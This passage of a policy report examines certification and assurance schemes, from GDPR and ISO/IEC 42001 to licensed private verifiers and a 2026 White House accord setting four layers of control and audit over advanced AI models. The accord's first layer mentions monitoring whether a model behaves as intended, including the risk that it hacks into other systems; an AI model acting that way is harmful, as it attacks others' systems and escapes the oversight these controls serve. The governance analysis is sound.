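The EU's General Data Protection Regulation encourages companies to have their handling of personal data certified. A national data-protection authority must first approve a scheme's criteria, which the authorities' joint board also examines. Certification brings a company little benefit. It may count in the company's favour when a regulator sets a fine, but the company stays fully responsible for obeying the law and gets no general presumption of compliance like the one that comes with a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Many companies already held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, which was easier to explain to customers even though it doesn't count under the regulation.

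The delays in cybersecurity had more to do with politics. The first EU scheme, for products such as smart cards, took more than four years, even though it built on methods that national agencies had used for decades. The European Commission requested another scheme, for cloud services, in 2019. It stalled over whether the highest grade should require protection from foreign governments' demands for data. France wanted such a rule, while other member states feared losing access to American providers. Testing could not settle this, because the governments disagreed about what the certificate was for. In January 2026, with the cloud scheme still unfinished, the Commission proposed a new law under which drafting would normally take 12 months. A deadline will help with technical work, but a dispute of this kind could still hold up adoption.

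Malta had the opposite problem, since its scheme was ready but no law or large buyer required the certificate. Most applicants would also have needed extra software, a heavy burden for a certificate that few customers outside Malta had heard of. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have surveyed the companies that stayed away. The pandemic and the small market may also have mattered.

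### New schemes for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 has spread much faster without any law behind it. By the end of 2025, two years after its publication, certificate holders included Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Microsoft and Anthropic. Audit firms could offer certification quickly because the standard resembles the management-system standards they already knew, and companies could combine the audit with their information-security audit. But the standard is easy to adopt partly because it requires little proof about any particular AI product, so its spread is weak evidence that AI products have become safer.

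Other schemes are starting to examine products. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, the British certifier, introduced three kinds of scheme in October, covering high-risk biometric systems (such as those that recognise faces), the performance of large language models, and the management of a product's risks. Separate schemes make sense because faces and text need very different tests. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so its new schemes start with a reputation that a start-up would need years to build. That reputation is little evidence that these tests are good, so buyers should still ask for the results of pilot audits.

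In October the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined with AIUC to offer a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Many business customers already ask for SOC 2 reports, so the pairing gives AIUC-1 a way to reach them that most new schemes lack.

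The British government has tried to strengthen the whole market for such services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies that offered AI assurance in 2024 and valued their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion. It projected that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Firms independent of the companies they assess make up only a small part of this market.

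The roadmap's main next steps were a consortium to write a code of ethics for people who assess AI, a list of the skills they need, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The department considered accrediting assurance firms but thought it too early, because an accreditor needs settled methods to check against. It saw more promise in eventually certifying or registering individual professionals. This order is sensible, though a code of ethics doesn't help a buyer choose between two tests. The Starmer government made these plans but left office in 2026, leaving its successor to carry them out.

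### Licensed private verifiers

Some American proposals would have the government license private organisations to set and check rules for AI developers. Clark and Hadfield (2019) set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and would lose their licences if their clients did not achieve the outcomes.

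In 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a similar but voluntary scheme. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. The Center for Democracy and Technology found in September 2026 that state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry had all proposed outside assessment.

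These plans are attractive because private bodies can hire scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can. They also offer a defence in court, which is a strong incentive to apply. The lack of such an incentive hampered European data-protection certificates.

But a legal reward can make forum shopping worse. If every licensed verifier offers the same defence, its value to the developer doesn't depend on the verifier's reputation. In the label example, suppose the defence is worth 10 from either verifier. The developer can expect 4 from the strict verifier and 9 from the lenient one. Buyers can't correct this by valuing the lenient label less, because the law has fixed most of its value. Preventing forum shopping then depends on whether the government can notice a lenient verifier and take away its licence.

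Lax verifiers are harder to spot when the risk is a rare disaster rather than an everyday fault. If a licensed verifier's clients cause many small accidents, the government can compare that verifier's record with others' within a year or two. But if a catastrophe happens only once in 20 years, ten years without one would prove little. For risks like that, the government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

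### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary approach that does not define the verifiers. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, archives the text.

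Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models agree to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including the risk that it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
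4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody deals with the problems.

This closely resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But the accord provides no equivalent of the detailed accounting and auditing standards that financial auditors apply, or of the PCAOB, which inspects their work. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice.

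The accord also has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress can't agree on. However, the text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Critics doubt that voluntary steps can be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

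The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, which is its most important omission for certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, including the one behind Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the omission is real.

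Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and others had already supported a proposal for filling it, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Developers use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

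Without a common definition, each company writes its own. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced its arrangements in October. It thinks evaluators need, among other things, independence, which rules out holding shares in the company, and expertise in testing advanced models. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Whether Accenture counts as independent of Anthropic depends on whose definition applies. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Even if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares, the partnership looks like the "other significant business" that the Forum's conditions forbid.

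The companies have since agreed to some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House published these commitments on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

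The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check, which is awkward. An auditor that arrives early can point out requirements that nobody could test, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. Each company also writes its own standards, so the auditors' conclusions may not be comparable. The published list refers only to an "auditor", while the accord itself allows an "auditor or evaluator", so it is unclear whether a research group like METR is enough or whether a company also needs an audit firm.

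There is a case for leaving auditor qualifications open for now, because strict ones written in 2026 would probably favour large, accredited audit firms over small research groups that understand the models better. The companies could still publish each auditor's name, financial ties, scope and access, so that outsiders could compare the six arrangements and start to work out which qualifications matter.

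### What a field of schemes needs

A field needs to be open to new schemes so that somebody can challenge a poor one. Lawmakers can accidentally shut out new schemes by naming one scheme in a statute, as Nevada did with the payment card standard. A safer statute states what a scheme must demonstrate and recognises any scheme that does so. Existing schemes can also keep newcomers out by controlling the data needed to design tests, so a regulator might require them to share anonymised reports of harm.

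Open entry also lets in bad schemes, so a field needs minimum standards. Retailers and food companies set them for food safety through the Global Food Safety Initiative, which began in 2000. It compares private schemes with a common benchmark, and many retailers accept a certificate from any scheme it recognises. For AI agents, the standards might require hidden tests, repeat checks of auditors' results and a record of complaints. They should not prescribe the test scenarios, because new schemes need room to improve on them. The standards should also rise over time, because a company that wants the easiest certificate will look for a scheme that only just meets them.

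Buyers can reward schemes that do more than the minimum if the schemes' results are comparable. Written rules are a poor basis for comparison, as forestry shows. A group of large buyers could instead send the same 20 agents, some with planted faults, through each rival scheme and publish the results. If one scheme passed 8 and another passed 18, buyers would know which label was easier to get. They would still need to know how many of the rejected agents were faulty, since a scheme can also reject sound ones.

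Finally, somebody must be able to close a scheme that has failed. Accreditors can withdraw accreditation, but a voluntary scheme can carry on without it. Regulators can stop accepting its certificates, and consumer-protection agencies can act against misleading seals, though they acted too late against TRUSTe. One reasonable trigger for closure would be evidence that certified products cause as much harm as similar uncertified ones. The regulator should first allow for differences between the companies, because a scheme that attracts the riskiest products may reduce harm and still have a poor record.

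A scheme needs a closure plan for the companies that rely on it. In October 2015, the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, under which more than 4,000 American companies had declared that they met European privacy principles. The companies immediately lost that legal basis for receiving personal data from Europe, and a replacement was not in place until the following July. The association's 40 companies could avoid such a gap if the association's rules named a successor in advance, or gave companies six months to pass another recognised scheme. Companies would still have to address urgent safety faults without waiting for the six months to end. The association would also give the next scheme its retired scenarios and complaint records, so that known faults would not have to be rediscovered.
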